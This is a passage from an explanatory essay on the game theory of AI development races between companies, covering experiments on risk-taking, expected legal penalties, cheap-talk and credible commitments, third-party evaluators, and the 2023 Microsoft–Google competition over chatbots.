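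Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. In the main analysis of 338 players, a player was more likely to choose unsafe development if the opponent had just done so.

This suggests that expectations about rivals may matter more than beliefs about risk, but the evidence is limited. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effect of the opponent's choice only after their planned tests had failed. Players were reacting to what opponents did rather than what they said. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone.

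### Making a binding rule less likely

Leaders can also affect a race by influencing lawmakers. Suppose the companies' estimates of the risks have already halved, and a proposed law would impose a penalty of 30 on any company that races. If the companies think the law has a 70% chance of passing, the expected penalty is 21, which is enough to make both pace. If a leader's testimony lowers their estimate to 60%, the expected penalty is 18, and each company will pace only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will too. If the testimony lowers their estimate of the law's chances to 30%, the expected penalty is 9, and both race.

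A leader may produce this effect by persuading only a few senators, without changing any other company's view of the danger. Arguments that have nothing to do with risk can also produce it. Abiri describes how supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The House passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law. In a submission to the government that March, OpenAI had warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Both arguments gave lawmakers a reason not to restrain American companies, and neither denied that AI was dangerous.

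The example assumes that the penalty would cover racing done before the law passed. If the law covered only later work, companies that expected it might hurry to finish before it passed. A leader who made such a law seem less likely could then slow the race for a while.

### Why promises to pace are weak evidence

If distrust causes races, leaders might be able to stop them by promising to limit how fast they develop AI. But rivals have little reason to believe such a promise if the speaker loses nothing by breaking it.

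In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied how much an expert can tell a listener when their interests partly differ. Suppose the danger of AI is between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. A company leader knows the true figure, and a regulator will match the strictness of its rules to its best guess of that figure. The leader wants rules one point weaker than a fully informed regulator would choose. He can't credibly report the exact figure, because he would be tempted to understate it and the regulator knows that.

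The leader can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 7. If he says "below", the regulator guesses 3.5, and if he says "above", it guesses 8.5. When the danger is exactly 7, he wants rules of strictness 6, halfway between the two guesses, so either answer suits him equally. He prefers to say "below" when the danger is lower and "above" when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted rules 2.5 or more points below the danger level, the regulator would learn nothing from him.

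Without any message, the regulator would guess 5. The leader's reassurance shifts that guess by 1.5 points, while a warning from the same leader shifts it by 3.5. This is a reason to take more notice when someone who profits from speed expresses alarm, as Alexandr Wang of Meta did in November, than when they offer reassurance. This reasoning doesn't apply if the speaker also profits from alarm, as Andreessen and Huang suspect some AI leaders do.

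In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out another problem with promises. In the invented example with the original risks, a company that intends to pace gains 70 if its rival paces too, because it gets 50 instead of −20. A company that secretly intends to race gains 50 if its rival paces, because it gets 40 instead of −10. Both want the rival to believe they will pace, so both have reason to promise it. The rival therefore learns very little from the promise about whether the company intends to keep it.

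Aumann may have been too pessimistic about people. In an experiment published in 2000, the economist Gary Charness found that such messages helped players cooperate, at least when players sent them before choosing what to do. But his players risked small sums, and a company that broke its word in an AI race might gain billions.

A leader's threat to race is easier to believe than a promise to slow down. In the invented example, a company is always worse off if its rival expects it to race, so it has no reason to pretend that it will. Leaders may therefore find it easier to start a race with words than to stop one. Khrushchev's boast is a partial exception, because he had something to gain from exaggerating. A leader who thinks he can frighten a rival into giving up, or impress investors, may also threaten to race without intending to.

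### Commitments that rivals can check

A company can make its promise more believable by arranging to lose something if it breaks the promise. Suppose Company A deposits 15 with an independent body and will forfeit the money if it races. With the original risks, A now does better by pacing, whatever B does. B can see this and expects A to pace, so B's best choice is to pace too, even without making a deposit.

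A deposit doesn't work once the companies believe the risks are half as large. A would have to deposit more than 20 to make its promise believable, and B would still race, because it would get 60 by racing and only 50 by holding back. A would then get 0, compared with 20 if it had raced too, so it has no reason to make the deposit. Whether one careful company can lead by example or all of them need a common rule therefore depends on how serious they think the danger is.

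Inspection can help even without a deposit. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can keep pacing at moderate levels of risk because each knows that the other will race if it cheats. That threat is weaker if new models stay secret for a while. When safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that cheats undetected for six months gains three months' worth of top-speed progress, and it keeps that lead after its rival responds. If the secret period is long enough, a firm does better by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by admitting embedded evaluators such as METR.

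Their conclusion seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest, mainly because the two models differ in timing. Teams in the older model choose their safety level once, so knowing about a rival can tempt them to cut corners but can't help them enforce an agreement. Firms in the newer model can watch each other and respond. Evaluators might get both advantages by confirming that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without telling its rivals how good its AI systems are.

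More openness doesn't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms have more reason to wait for a rival to stop first if they would learn of its decision quickly. When trust is moderate, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore make an early stop harder to sustain, while a larger improvement makes it possible again.

### Microsoft and Google in 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model. In an interview with The Verge published that day, Nadella said he hoped Google would want to "come out and show that they can dance". He added, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

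Nadella's remark didn't dismiss any danger or oppose any law, so it can test only one of the three effects, whether a leader's words make a rival expect a race. He plainly announced that Microsoft would not hold back, and Google did speed up. It opened its chatbot, Bard, to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In April it merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind.

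But Nadella's remark can't have caused Google's first moves, which came before he spoke. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. In January the paper reported that Google planned to unveil more than 20 AI products that year and had discussed, in a company presentation, recalibrating how much risk to accept when releasing them. Google announced Bard on 6 February, the day before the interview appeared.

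The cause of Google's decisions in March and April is harder to establish. By then Google had seen both Nadella's remark and the new Bing, which threatened its most profitable business. Microsoft had also put billions of dollars into OpenAI. A Google executive who had never read the interview would have had the same commercial reasons to hurry. The remark added little information, because the launch had already shown that Microsoft was racing.

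The words themselves may still have had an effect. Public taunting can make a slow response more embarrassing, which in Armstrong and colleagues' terms raises enmity. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Bloomberg in 2024 that one way to go wrong is to play to "someone else's dance music". That is some evidence that he remembered the taunt, but he was denying that it had guided him, as most chief executives would. Testifying in the antitrust case against Google in October 2023, Nadella attributed his excitement to the exuberance of someone with about 3% of the search market.

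Internal Google messages could help settle the question if they showed executives changing a launch date because of the interview. Without such messages, the timing suggests that Google was responding mostly to ChatGPT and the Bing launch, and only a little to Nadella's words.

### What the models leave out

Each company in these models cares about one rival, or several identical ones. A real chief executive speaks to investors, customers, employees, lawmakers and rivals at the same time. A leader who tells investors that his company will move faster than anyone may not mean it as a threat, but his rivals hear it too. They might sensibly discount it as a sales pitch, or decide that ignoring it is too risky. The invented example treats *p* as a single number and includes no method for a company to estimate it.

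The models also don't include companies that supply the racers. Nvidia isn't trying to build superintelligence before its customers do, so Huang's statements can't be promises or threats about his own pace. He can still influence what developers, investors and lawmakers believe about the danger. A supplier that earned 10 from each company that raced would earn 20 if both raced and nothing if both paced, so it would prefer the outcome that is worst for its customers taken together. A catastrophe would hurt the supplier too, but it might weigh that danger differently.

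The models of company races include governments only as a possible source of penalties. But a government that fears falling behind may subsidise racing instead of punishing it. Emery-Xu and colleagues do model states, but the only danger in their race is an accident with the technology, which leaves out the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each overestimate their own strength and both expect to win. A company leader's boast about how far ahead his country is could then raise the risk of war, whether or not it affects how fast companies train their models.

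Finally, the public loses nothing from pacing in the invented example, because the prize is 100 however long it takes to win. If faster AI would cure diseases sooner, some racing might be worth some risk, and a dismissal that encouraged racing could do good. The example is still useful for working out how companies respond to what they believe, but a government can't use it to decide how much risk to accept.
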